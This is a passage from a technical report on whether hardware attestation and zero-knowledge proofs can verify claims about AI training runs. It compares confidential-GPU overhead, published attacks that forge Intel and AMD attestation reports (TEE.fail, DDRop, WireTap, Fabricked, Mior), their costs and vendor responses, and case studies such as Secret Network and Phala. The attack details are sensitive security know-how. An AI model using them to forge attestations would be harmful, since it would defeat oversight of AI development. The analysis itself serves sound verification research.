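Other inference tests used a single H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* reports response times about 21% to 30% longer in confidential mode. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports throughput 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode when a server kept swapping models. Each swap sent a whole model through the encrypted link to the GPU. A training job does this mainly when it starts or restarts.

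The largest model in the training measurements is Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers ran it only long enough to time it. Verma and Drean also mention measuring later-stage training of Kimi K2-Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters, on several Hopper GPUs, but they give no figures.

### Why many servers are harder

If the 13% slowdown held across a whole cluster, the 67-day Llama 3.1 run would take about 76 days. But that run spanned 2,048 servers, and nobody has published measurements of how much confidential computing slows the connections between servers.

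In an ordinary cluster, a network card can use *GPUDirect RDMA* to read gradients directly from a GPU's memory and send them to a GPU in another server, bypassing the CPUs. Confidential mode blocks this, so the gradients have to pass from the first GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the second GPU. Both transfers between GPU and CPU use the slow encrypted link. Lee and colleagues expect encryption on the CPUs to become the main bottleneck once a job extends beyond one server.

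Suppose each GPU has to send 10 gigabytes of gradients to another server at every step. A 50-gigabyte-per-second network card, common in H100 clusters, could send them in 0.2 seconds. If data left the GPU at only 10 gigabytes per second, getting the gradients out would take one second. Developers could hide some of this delay by running calculations while the GPUs send data, but how much depends on the model and how they divide it among the GPUs.

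Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, and they left out startup and attestation. Startup time matters because large jobs restart often. Meta's job stopped 466 times in 54 days, so one extra minute per restart would have added almost eight hours, or 0.6% of the period, and ten extra minutes would have added 6%.

Confidential mode also makes a large job harder to tune. It disables NVIDIA's usual tools for timing individual GPU routines, because the timings could reveal secrets. Engineers would probably have to find bottlenecks in ordinary mode, where the delays specific to confidential mode don't appear.

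### New hardware and NVIDIA's claims

The industry plans to fix the slow link with the *TEE Device Interface Security Protocol* (TDISP), which lets a confidential virtual machine accept a device, such as a GPU or network card, into its protected boundary. The device can then read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly, and hardware encrypts the traffic between them. This would remove the staging buffer. If both the GPU and the network card supported TDISP, they could transfer data directly to each other in confidential mode.

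TDISP needs support from the processors, the devices and the operating system. It was not available on the B200 system that Asad and Grunseid tested in 2026, and Verma and Drean write that Linux kernel support is still to come. It would also give a verifier more to check, because a network card inside the boundary would need its own attestation report.

NVIDIA's newest platform, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends confidential computing from one server to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA describes the chips and their interconnects as a single security domain with "near-native performance". VentureBeat reported from the platform's announcement at the CES 2026 trade show that the rack encrypts every connection between the chips. NVIDIA now lists Vera Rubin as in full production, but has not published training times for the rack with confidential mode on and off.

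A rack-sized domain would let a developer split a large model across 72 GPUs without sending data over the slower route between servers. But a frontier run would not fit in one rack. The 16,384 GPUs in the Llama 3.1 run would fill 228 racks, and gradients would still have to travel between them.

At a June conference, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) presented a multi-node design for confidential computing on Vera Rubin. The talk's abstract gives no speeds. One challenge it lists is attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as a single system. The verifier has to be sure that all the attestation reports come from devices connected to each other, as with the CPU and GPU reports from a single server.

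## Who could forge a hardware attestation?

A verifier accepts an attestation report because it is signed with a key that the chip's manufacturer certified. The signature does not show that the key was inside a chip when it was used, or that the measurements are true. Anyone who obtains a certified key, or makes a genuine chip sign false measurements, can report a training run that never happened and pass the verifier's checks.

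### The manufacturer

Anyone who can certify chip keys can forge an attestation without owning a chip. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA each hold a root key, which they use to certify the keys of individual chips. Suppose an Intel employee with access to the certifying system creates a key on a laptop and certifies it as belonging to a Xeon processor. The employee can then sign a report containing any measurements and any REPORTDATA, and a verifier who follows the certificates back to Intel's root will find nothing wrong. For this reason, Gloria Z considers the origin of the keys the hardest part of trusted hardware to accept.

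Hackers who broke into the certifying system could do the same, and so could a government that compelled the company to help. No case of this is publicly known, and a chipmaker caught doing it would lose a lot of business. That may be enough for a company renting a cloud server, but it is much weaker reassurance for the parties to a treaty. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. Gloria Z argues that collusion by vendors is not far-fetched when national security is at stake, and that relying only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable.

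Outsiders can check only part of what these companies build. Intel invited Microsoft to review TDX, and the review covered the TDX module and the two programs that load it. All three depend on a component called MCHECK, which was outside the review's scope. The review also left out SGX, the older technology, so it did not cover the quoting enclave, the SGX-protected program that signs the reports.

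AMD's record suggests that outside scrutiny finds faults. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) recounts that an early audit by AMD and Google found several vulnerabilities in the firmware of AMD's security processor. AMD published part of that firmware in 2023, and the researcher Tom Dohrmann then found more, including some caused by typing errors. AMD has published nothing about how its chips protect the secret from which they derive their attestation keys, so Shen and Qin had to work it out from the firmware. They found that AMD had designed error checks for the secret but left them switched off.

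### Ways to trust the manufacturer less

Caliptra and OpenTitan are open designs for a chip's root of trust, the small block of circuitry that protects the chip's keys and checks the first firmware it runs. Anyone can search the designs for mistakes or backdoors, and Gloria Z notes that some open designs have reached commercial products such as Chromebooks. But a buyer cannot easily tell whether the factory followed the published design. An inspector with access to the factory could check, though everyone else would then have to trust the inspector.

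An open root of trust also leaves the rest of the processor's design unpublished, including the memory encryption that the cheapest successful attacks have exploited. Publishing that design might not have prevented those attacks. Intel described the limits of its server memory encryption in 2021, four years before researchers exploited them to steal attestation keys.

A *physically unclonable function* derives a key from tiny random manufacturing differences between chips. Nobody has to create the key elsewhere and load it into the chip, so the factory has no copy to leak. Gloria Z mentions this as a possible way to avoid trusting whoever supplied the keys. But the verifier still needs someone to list the keys that belong to genuine chips, and a dishonest manufacturer could add the key from the laptop to that list.

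Several organizations could share the power to certify. With a *threshold signature*, for example, at least three of five organizations in different countries would have to cooperate to sign a certificate, so no single company or government could certify a false key. The organizations would need to know that each key they certified was inside a real chip, which probably means having people at the factory. Sharing the power would not stop a thief from extracting a properly certified key from a properly made chip.

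Using chips from several vendors helps only if each vendor's hardware supports the whole claim. In a confidential GPU job today, the Intel report covers the training program and the NVIDIA report covers the GPU, so a false report from either one can spoil the evidence. Suppose each vendor independently has a 10% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least one of them is compromised is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

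If the developer instead repeated the run on two complete systems with no vendor in common, a forger would have to compromise both, and the chance would fall to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. This would roughly double the cost of training. The 1% is optimistic, because Intel and AMD use similar memory encryption and the same kinds of attack have worked against both.

### Secrecy and integrity

Most research on breaking confidential computing concerns attacks on *secrecy*, in which a cloud company reads data that its customer wanted to hide. A developer making a claim about its own training run already has the data and the weights, so it gains nothing by reading them. The verifier worries mainly about *integrity*, which is lost if the report is false or if the host changes the computation without changing the report.

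An attack that can only read memory also compromises integrity if it reads the secret attestation key. The published attacks therefore differ a good deal in what they mean for a training claim, even when they use similar techniques.

Speculative-execution attacks exploit work that a processor does before it knows whether it will need the results. Traces of that work can reveal protected data. *SKYFALL*, made public in November 2026, used such traces to read the state of AMD confidential virtual machines. The attack is a serious problem for a customer with secrets, but it does not by itself produce a false attestation report.

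Fault attacks make the processor miscalculate. Shen and Qin describe earlier work by Buhren and colleagues (2021), who disturbed the voltage supply of AMD processors and obtained the secrets behind their attestation keys. This required opening the server, but other fault attacks need only software. StackWarp, which The Hacker News (2026) reported in January, lets a malicious host run code in the kernel of an AMD confidential virtual machine. The host could then change a training program after launch, and the attestation report would still describe the approved program. AMD released microcode fixes in July and October 2025.

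Encrypted memory can also leak information through its patterns. Server processors from Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who sees a ciphertext reappear learns something about the data without decrypting it. AMD's ciphertext hiding feature stops the host's software from reading the encrypted memory, but someone who taps the wires to the memory can still see it.

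An *interposer* is a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the processor. Keysight (2025) prices two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, at $50 to $1,000. Both work only on servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap recorded memory traffic and yielded the quoting enclave's signing key, while Battering RAM gave access to protected memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) extended the recording method to current DDR5 servers. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed how to interfere with DDR5 memory as well as observe it.

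Some recent attacks on AMD servers need no equipment. Fabricked and Mior corrupt the protection of confidential virtual machines while the server starts up. Tom's Hardware reported that Fabricked worked every time and could forge attestation reports, and *Mior* (2026) describes the same result by a different method.

| Attack | Access needed and rough cost | Products | What the researchers obtained | Threat to a training claim |
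|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKYFALL | Control of the host's software | AMD SEV-SNP | Data from confidential virtual machines | None shown |
| Voltage faults | An opened server and fault equipment | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 3 | Secrets behind attestation keys | Forged reports |
| StackWarp | Control of the host's software | AMD SEV-SNP | Control inside a virtual machine | An altered run with a valid report |
| Encrypted-memory patterns | Control of the host's software | AMD SEV-SNP without ciphertext hiding | Some or all of a program's secrets | None, unless a signing key leaks |
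| WireTap | Physical access, up to $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | A report-signing key | Forged reports |
| Battering RAM | Physical access, about $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Access to protected memory | Forged reports and altered runs |
| TEE.fail | Physical access, under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys, and secrets from AMD virtual machines | Forged reports on Intel |
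| DDRop | Brief physical access, about $159 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | False launch measurements on TDX | Forged reports on Intel |
| Fabricked and Mior | Control of the host's software, including start-up firmware for Mior | AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory and false reports | Forged reports and altered runs |

All of these attacks also assume that the attacker controls the host's software where they need it, and confidential computing is designed for that situation. None of them extracted a key from an NVIDIA GPU, but TEE.fail showed that a forger doesn't need one.

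### TEE.fail

Published estimates had put the equipment for tapping a server's memory at around $170,000. For TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They wanted to know whether a hobbyist could do it, because many operators of trusted hardware had dismissed physical attacks as laboratory exercises.

The researchers' main target was the *provisioning certification key*, which an Intel machine uses to certify its own attestation key. They extracted this key from a machine that Intel's verification service rated "UpToDate", meaning that the machine had every current security fix. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer, without trusted hardware.

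The researchers showed only a loss of secrecy on AMD, compared with a complete loss of integrity on Intel. On a Zen 5 server with ciphertext hiding switched on, they recovered a signing key from ordinary cryptographic software inside a confidential virtual machine. The key belonged to the program in the virtual machine, not to AMD's attestation system.

They then attacked NVIDIA's confidential computing without breaking the GPU's protections. They obtained a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer and presented it with their forged Intel report. Their GPU work passed as confidential, although it ran unprotected. This worked because the verifier relies on the CPU's report to establish that the CPU and GPU belong together. CENSUS, for instance, had linked the two by putting a certificate's hash in REPORTDATA, but a forger can write anything in that field.

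In the earlier example of one job on eight GPUs, a developer with a stolen Intel key could forge a report containing the expected firmware measurements, the approved training program, the verifier's nonce, and hashes of any data and weights. The eight GPU reports would still have to come from genuine GPUs, but those GPUs could be idle in another building. Every row of the verifier's table would match even if no training had taken place.

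The attack needs physical access and control of the operating system's kernel, and the researchers had to slow down the memory so their old equipment could keep up. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory. However, a forged report looks like a real one, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected, and repeats an earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

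The companies had deliberately given up some security to protect more memory. Early SGX, on desktop processors, used stronger encryption but could protect only a small amount of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel moved to deterministic encryption to raise the limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel also gave up protection against *replay*, in which an attacker puts back an old encrypted value. (This is unrelated to replaying training steps.) Intel (2025) states that its server memory encryption offers no integrity or anti-replay protection against someone with physical access. The company therefore did not plan to list the earlier interposer attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

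Critics think the scope leaves out the problem that the technology is sold to solve. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says of physical access, "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Ars Technica's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* points out that all three chipmakers promote the technology for servers in remote places, where physical access is a leading threat.

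Intel and AMD did document the limit. A customer of a large cloud company may reasonably rely on the company's locked doors and cameras, but a verifier of a training claim often cannot, because the people making the claim control access to the building.

Existing processors will keep this weakness. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption engine with a microcode update, and they expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers behind the related Battering RAM attack think a real defence would require redesigning memory encryption.

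### Attacks since TEE.fail

After Battering RAM, Intel's main suggestion was an optional *cryptographic integrity* mode, which lets the processor detect some kinds of tampering with encrypted memory. The mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. DDRop tested how much this mode helps.

De Meulemeester and colleagues exploited the missing protection against replay. Their board drops some updates to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The parts cost $159 per board when ordered for ten boards, excluding development and assembly. Someone can install the board in minutes, and it runs at full memory speed, so no slowdown reveals it. Once the board is installed, the attacker works entirely through software.

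Researchers demonstrated two attacks on TDX. In TDX's default mode, they switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory and restored the original settings. The customer's attestation status did not change. Cryptographic integrity mode would have prevented this, because the customer's memory uses a different encryption key from the attacker's.

The other attack still works in the stronger mode. The attacker starts a virtual machine running any software they like and replaces its launch measurement with that of an approved machine. Intel's quoting system then signs the false measurement. A dishonest developer is in a similar position, because they want to misdescribe their own virtual machine and don't need to break into someone else's. The protection Intel recommends therefore does not prevent the attack that matters most for a training claim.

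DDRop also shows that a report can be false even if the key never leaves the genuine processor, so a verifier can't treat an intact key as proof that the report is true.

The software attacks on AMD are easier to fix and to carry out. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior can read and change a virtual machine's memory and fake its attestation report. The attacker needs control of both the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and the BIOS, which starts the server. A company running its own data centre controls both, unlike a cloud customer. The Hacker News notes that AMD lists a firmware update for Mior and a microcode update for SKYFALL, both dated August, before the attacks became public in November.

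### When the trainer owns the machines

A developer can attack the hardware in its own servers more easily than an intruder in somebody else's data centre, who has to get past guards, work quickly and leave no trace. The developer can take a server out of its rack and spend a month on it, and has thousands more processors if the first one breaks. De Meulemeester and colleagues list insiders, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as routes to physical access, but the owner of the machines already has physical access.

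Many proposals for attesting AI training do not address physical tampering. PAL\*M (Chantasantitam et al.), for example, excludes memory interposers and physically swapped GPUs from its threat model. The paper's mathematical check of the protocol is still useful, but it does not cover a developer who opens the server.

A verifier can respond by accepting reports only from machines in places it trusts. Chuang and colleagues describe two versions that some operators have begun to adopt. In one, a cloud company helps check the hardware's location, and in the other, the verifier keeps a list of individual processors known to be in secure buildings. Intel suggests that platform owners identify which processors' certificates they hold, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes providing evidence of which data centre is running a confidential virtual machine.

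An ordinary attestation report does not include location, so a verifier has to establish it separately. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a report to an encrypted connection. With all seven, a client could check a legitimate server and still end up sending its data to a malicious one.

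A list of processors would make forgery take more work, because a thief with one stolen key can sign only as the processor it came from. To imitate the Llama 3.1 run, a developer would have to provide reports from 2,048 different servers, so it would need many stolen keys or tampered machines. This is unlikely to stop a large developer. The parts for 2,048 DDRop boards would cost about $326,000 at the published price, far less than 16,384 H100 GPUs, although somebody would also have to install the boards and keep the work secret.

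These measures work best when the developer rents machines from a cloud company that has no stake in the claim. They also require the verifier to trust an operator, which confidential computing was meant to make unnecessary. If the developer owns the data centre, a list of its processors shows only that the developer physically controls them. The verifier would need its own inspectors, seals or cameras.

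### Updates and versioned keys

Vendors fix software-based attacks with new firmware, and the verifier has to reject reports from machines that have not installed it. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives the minimum version numbers that a report should contain after the fix for Fabricked. The check works only if a machine running old firmware cannot report a newer version number.

AMD enforces the rule by giving each firmware version a different key. In simplified form, the chip has a permanent root secret, which serves as the secret for version 255, the highest possible. The secret for each lower version is a hash of the one above it:

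sᵥ₋₁ = h(sᵥ)

A chip running version 10 receives only s₁₀. It can calculate s₉ by hashing s₁₀, but it cannot reverse the hash to find s₁₁. So a thief who steals s₁₀ can forge reports for version 10 and below, but a verifier who requires version 11 will reject those forgeries.

The scheme depends on nobody learning the root secret. In May 2026, Shen and Qin published a way to extract it from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP, using software alone. The attacker must control the host and be able to install old firmware, which the owner of a server can do. With the root secret, the attacker can calculate the key for every version, including versions AMD has not yet released, so a Milan report with the latest version number proves very little.

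AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the method begins with a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. But the flaw is in start-up code that is permanently part of the chip, so AMD cannot rewrite it. A verifier would probably be safest refusing all reports from Milan processors. Shen and Qin did not demonstrate the attack on later generations.

### Revocation and old reports

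If the manufacturer learns that someone has stolen a key, it can *revoke* the key by adding the key's certificate to a published list. The TEE.fail team had built an online bot that produced fake reports with a genuine Intel key. In November 2025, Intel updated its revocation lists so that those reports would fail verification, and asked verifiers to download the new version. The checking tool supplied with the bot used a saved copy of the old list, so it kept accepting the fakes.

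Intel could do this because the researchers had made their forgeries public. A developer who forged reports about only its own training runs would give Intel little reason to investigate. With DDRop there may be no stolen key, and Intel would have to discover which machine had been tampered with. Revocation also doesn't protect against a dishonest manufacturer, because the manufacturer controls the list.

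Revocation raises a harder question about whether the verifier should keep trusting reports it has already accepted. A signature does not prove when it was made, so a thief who has the key can write any date into a report. If a developer finishes a run in March, somebody steals the processor's key in June, and the manufacturer revokes it in November, the thief could have signed a false report after June and dated it March.

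- If the verifier received the report in March and kept a record of when it arrived, the theft does not affect it.
- If the report is dated March but nobody outside the company saw it until August, the verifier cannot tell whether it is genuine.
- A verifier who checks either report in December against the current list will reject it, including the honest one.

A developer can reduce the problem by publishing a hash of each report in a public log as soon as the hardware signs it. The log shows that the report existed by a certain date, so nobody could have forged it after that. But it doesn't show when the key leaked. A theft discovered in November might have happened in January, so if the developer is the suspected thief, even a report logged in March is in doubt.

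A nonce does not protect against a stolen key, because the thief can sign a fresh nonce as easily as the chip can. Once a verifier has reason to doubt the key, an honest developer needs other evidence that the run took place, such as saved checkpoints that let the verifier recompute part of the training.

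## How have deployed systems that relied on trusted hardware fared?

Researchers have broken the trusted hardware behind several real products, and they are the only known attackers in the cases below. Most operators responded by restricting who could run the machines, which does little to support a training claim if the developer making the claim runs the machines.

| System | What it promised | What researchers did | How long exposure lasted | What the operator changed |
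|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerDVD, 2022 | Viewers can play protected discs on a PC but not copy them | Obtained the disc keys | Four years after the flaw became public, and probably longer | Probably nothing |
| Secret Network, 2022 | Outsiders cannot read users' blockchain transactions | Extracted the master key | Eight weeks after the flaw became public, but the key opened two years of transactions | Shut out vulnerable machines and replaced the key |
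| Secret Network, 2025 | The same | Obtained the test network's master key with a forged report | Not known | Stopped admitting unapproved machines and replaced the key |
| Phala, 2025 | Customers can run private programs on other people's machines | Forged reports for SGX and TDX systems | Not known, and the hardware weakness remains | Dropped SGX, then relied on approved processors in guarded buildings |
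| BuilderNet, 2025 | Operators cannot exploit users' trades | Broke a copy in a laboratory | None shown in the live service | Nothing, because it already restricted operators and locations |

### PowerDVD

Of these cases, PowerDVD most resembles a training claim, because the machine's owner had a reason to cheat. PowerDVD, made by CyberLink, was the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs. It kept the disc decryption keys inside an *enclave*, a program protected by SGX. CyberLink's server sent the keys only to an enclave that passed attestation.

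In *SoK: SGX.Fail*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues used a known flaw, Foreshadow, to extract the attestation keys from an unpatched Intel processor. They wrote a version of Intel's quoting enclave that signed whatever measurements they chose. Then they ran CyberLink's key-downloading program as ordinary software, outside SGX, and the server sent it the disc keys. They used those keys to play a disc in a free video player on a Linux machine without SGX support.

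Foreshadow had been public since August 2018. Intel's service correctly labelled the machine as out of date, but CyberLink accepted it anyway. Refusing would have locked out many paying customers, because the fixes came in BIOS updates that owners had to install by hand. Manufacturers were also slow to release the updates. Van Schaik and colleagues found median delays across six of them ranging from 25 days at HP to 125 days at Lenovo. They expected CyberLink to go on accepting outdated machines, and suggested giving small groups of customers different keys, so that a pirated film would show which key to revoke.

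A verifier of training claims could be stricter than CyberLink about requiring updates, since a data centre can install them faster than film viewers can. But requiring updates would not have stopped TEE.fail, which extracted its key from a fully updated machine.

### Secret Network

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called *nodes*, maintain together. Most blockchains are public, but Secret Network encrypts its transactions. In 2022, every Secret Network node held the same master key inside an SGX enclave, and a new node received the key after passing attestation.

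In August 2022, researchers published a flaw that let attackers read secrets from some SGX processors. Intel had known about it since December 2021, but its verification service didn't immediately reject unpatched machines, because manufacturers needed time to distribute the fix. Intel planned to start rejecting them by March 2023. In the meantime, van Schaik and colleagues bought a vulnerable server, joined Secret Network with it and extracted the network's master key. Secret Network stopped registering new nodes on 4 October, within days of hearing from them, and Intel brought its deadline forward to November 2022 for some machines.

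The network had never changed its master key, so anyone who stole it could have read every transaction since the launch of its private contracts in 2020. The network later replaced the key, but this protected only new transactions.

An attacker could not have stolen funds or created new money, because Secret Network's nodes agreed on the ledger through a voting system that did not use SGX. The hardware failure therefore compromised users' privacy but not the ledger's integrity. A hardware attestation of training has no separate system to protect its integrity if the hardware fails.

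Secret Network and the researchers disagreed about whether anyone else had taken the key. Secret Network (2022) counted about 20 vulnerable machines that had joined since the flaw became public, including the researchers' own, and linked nearly all the others to known participants. It was confident that no data had leaked. On their website, *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the researchers wrote that there was "no way to know for certain". An attacker could have used an existing node to prepare an encrypted copy of the key for a vulnerable machine, without leaving a record on the blockchain, and then extracted the key months later. Secret Network considered such offline attacks possible in theory but implausible. Its count can't rule them out, because it includes only machines that registered openly.

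In 2025, the WireTap researchers joined Secret Network's test network with a forged attestation report and received that network's master key. On its main network, Secret Network then suspended new registrations, limited participation to a list of trusted nodes and replaced the master key in case someone else had discovered the technique, though it had no evidence that anyone had.

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues then reached the master key another way, by reading a node's private key from its enclave's memory traffic. They did not touch the attestation system, so better protection for Intel's attestation keys would not have prevented this.

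### Phala and BuilderNet

Phala runs private programs for customers on hardware that hides the data from the machines' operators. After the 2022 break of Secret Network, Phala argued that it was safe from the same attack, partly because Secret Network had given every node the same key and so was only as secure as its least secure machine.

SecurityWeek reports that the WireTap attack on Phala extracted keys protecting contract data. Phala (2025) replied that its master key was safe with a closed group of machines that had admitted no new members. On 30 September it announced that it was replacing SGX with TDX, which it called "hardened against physical bus-level attacks", but TEE.fail broke TDX four weeks later.

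Chuang and colleagues used their forged TDX report and borrowed NVIDIA evidence to impersonate two applications built with Phala's software, a programming notebook service and a front end for a language model. Phala replied that the attack was not feasible against its servers because they were in guarded data centres. It also said that customers could check that their programs ran only on approved processors.

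BuilderNet is a service whose operators choose and order transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. A dishonest operator could see a large pending purchase, buy first and profit when the price rose. BuilderNet runs its software in TDX and lets outsiders rebuild the software image and compare it with the attested measurements. Chuang and colleagues showed on a laboratory copy that a malicious operator could steal configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

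Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, changed nothing in response. The live service accepts only approved operators in vetted cloud data centres and checks their network addresses as well as their attestation reports. These restrictions make the laboratory attack much harder to repeat. BuilderNet is therefore weak evidence that the hardware itself is secure, since the restrictions may have protected the service instead.

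Flashbots relied on trusted people again in August 2026. Its *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) listed two flaws in Intel's TDX module and microcode that were relevant to the company's systems. Flashbots still had to patch the machines running BuilderNet, but saw little danger because no untrusted person had privileged access to them.

An engineer at the blockchain company Ritual surveyed the responses to WireTap and TEE.fail in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Every network that published a response either already restricted who could join or began to do so, instead of admitting anyone with a valid attestation report. The survey also reports that a service from the company Automata, which many blockchain projects use to check Intel attestation reports, accepted a TEE.fail forgery on a test network.

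### Signal, Apple and WhatsApp

Three services with far more users don't appear to have lost user data through their trusted hardware, though researchers have found weaknesses that affect two of them.

Signal's contact discovery shows people which of their contacts also use the messaging app. A phone sends the contacts' numbers to an SGX enclave, which compares them with Signal's list of users, so Signal's staff never see them. *SGAxe* describes an attack that extracted an SGX attestation key and let the researchers pass off fake enclaves as genuine, and it examines the consequences for Signal. Someone with such a key and control of Signal's servers could have collected address books, but could not have read messages, because phones encrypt those before sending them.

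Apple's Private Cloud Compute answers AI requests that are too demanding for a phone, and WhatsApp's Private Processing summarizes messages. Both companies promise they cannot read the requests. Apple also designs the chips in its servers, so a user who doesn't trust Apple as the operator still has to trust it as the chip designer.

Trail of Bits found serious measurement gaps in WhatsApp's system before launch. In July 2026, SC Media reported that the system was also among those affected by the weakness in linking attestation reports to encrypted connections. The weakness received a high severity rating.

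### The added layers

According to Gloria Z, the services from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil combine attestation with several other measures that limit what an attacker can gain.

A *public log* lists the software releases that an operator may run. If users' devices reject any software that isn't in the log, the operator can't prepare a special version to spy on one person without publishing evidence of it. A similar log of approved training programs would let several verifiers confirm that they had reviewed the same code, but it would not expose forged reports.

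Relays between the user and the servers can hide who sent each request. An attacker who has broken into one server out of 1,000 then receives about 0.1% of the requests and can't choose whose they are. Training has no such protection, because the developer chooses the machines and can pick ones it has tampered with.

*Key rotation*, the regular replacement of keys, limits what a stolen key can decrypt. Secret Network's *Consensus seed rotation* explains that the original key would have decrypted the entire network's state. After a rotation, a thief with only the old key can read old data but not new data. Similarly, replacing a stolen attestation key would still leave earlier reports in doubt.

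The main defence against cheap physical attacks is now to control the building where the machines are kept, but cloud companies differ in how well they can prove that they do. The Ritual engineer found that Google's TDX reports contained no signature showing that a machine was in a Google data centre, so anyone could run Google's published firmware on their own TDX server and get a report that looked the same. Microsoft and Amazon do sign evidence that a machine is in their data centres, although Amazon's system does not encrypt memory and customers must trust Amazon outright.

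Intel designed *Platform Ownership Endorsement* as a standard way for any hosting company to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools for it were not available at the time of the survey. Proof of Cloud, which Phala and Secret Network support, sends people to check the hardware instead. Each processor needs a separate check, and the project's planned public registry could not yet answer queries. Phala's statement that anyone could confirm the location of every machine was therefore not yet true.

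Proof of location also can't show the parties to a treaty whether a government with legal power over a cloud company has ordered it to cooperate in secret. The signed statement about the building would be true either way.

### From protecting secrets to proving training

Most of these systems protect a customer's secrets from an outside operator. The customer wants the protection to work and can move elsewhere if the operator looks unreliable. When a developer makes a claim about a training run, it often owns the machines, picks the staff and benefits from a false report. Relying on the restrictions that protected BuilderNet would then mean trusting the developer to vouch for itself.

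Adding operators also makes secrecy harder to protect but integrity easier to check. The Ritual engineer points out that every additional operator who holds a secret might leak it. But if several operators run the same program, a single honest one can expose a wrong result. Blockchain nodes already repeat each other's work, since many of them process the same small transactions, whereas an AI developer would have to pay for a second training run.

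The lack of known criminal attacks is less reassuring for training than for the other uses. Someone who sold pirated films or emptied accounts would leave victims and evidence. A forged training report harms nobody in an obvious way, and the only people who know about it have a reason to keep quiet. Suppose developers had forged ten reports, and each forgery had a 5% chance of coming to light. The chance that the public would have heard of none of them is

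0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

The 5% figure is only an illustration, but nobody has the data to replace it with a measured one. None of the services described here was built to attest training, so their records contain no training reports, honest or forged, to count.

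## How does a zero-knowledge proof of training work?

The hardware forgeries described so far needed a certified key or a chip that could be made to sign false measurements. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the verifier checks equations that the numbers in the run must satisfy, so the proof does not rely on a secure key or chip.

### What the prover proves

The prover publishes commitments to the training data, the starting weights w₀ and the final weights w_N, where N is the number of steps. Both sides know the procedure, including the model design, the order of the batches and the update rule U. The prover then shows that it knows data and weights that match the commitments and satisfy this equation at every step t from 0 to N − 1:

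(wₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = U(wₜ, sₜ, ∇L(wₜ, Bₜ))

The verifier receives only the commitments and the proof. If the model design is secret, the prover can commit to that too.

Garg and colleagues first formulated zero-knowledge proofs of training in 2023. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), they proved that a committed model came from running a declared learning algorithm on a committed dataset. Their protocol was practical only for very simple models such as logistic regression, which has a single layer of weights. Later researchers looked for more efficient ways to prove the same claim for deep networks.

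### From decimals to integers

Most proof systems work in a *finite field*, which consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and replaces every result with its remainder after division by p. Weights are decimals, so the prover multiplies them by a fixed scale and rounds. With a scale of 256, the weight 0.75 becomes 192, and −0.5 becomes −128, which is p − 128 in the field.

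This is *fixed-point* arithmetic. Multiplying two scaled numbers also multiplies their scales. For example, 192 × (−128) = −24,576, which represents −0.375 at a scale of 65,536. The prover divides by 256 to return to the original scale and must prove that it rounded correctly.

Using remainders can let a prover cheat. Modulo 101, the numbers 150 and 49 are the same, so a prover could swap one for the other if the true value can exceed 100. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for running language models that uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, because GPUs work well with small numbers. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can already reach about 540 million, so Solberg had to prove a bound for every equation to rule out any value wrapping around. Some earlier systems use primes of about 254 bits, which are far larger than such sums but make the arithmetic slower.

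### One training step as equations

An example is a network with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂. X holds a batch of inputs, Y holds the correct answers, and the error is half the sum of squared differences between the network's outputs and Y.

| Part of the step | Equation |
|---|---|
| First layer | Z = XW₁ |
| Nonlinear function | A = f(Z) |
| Second layer and its error | E = AW₂ − Y |
| Gradient for W₂ | G₂ = AᵀE |
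| Gradient for W₁ | G₁ = Xᵀ((EW₂ᵀ) ⊙ f′(Z)) |
| Update | new W₁ = W₁ − ηG₁, new W₂ = W₂ − ηG₂ |

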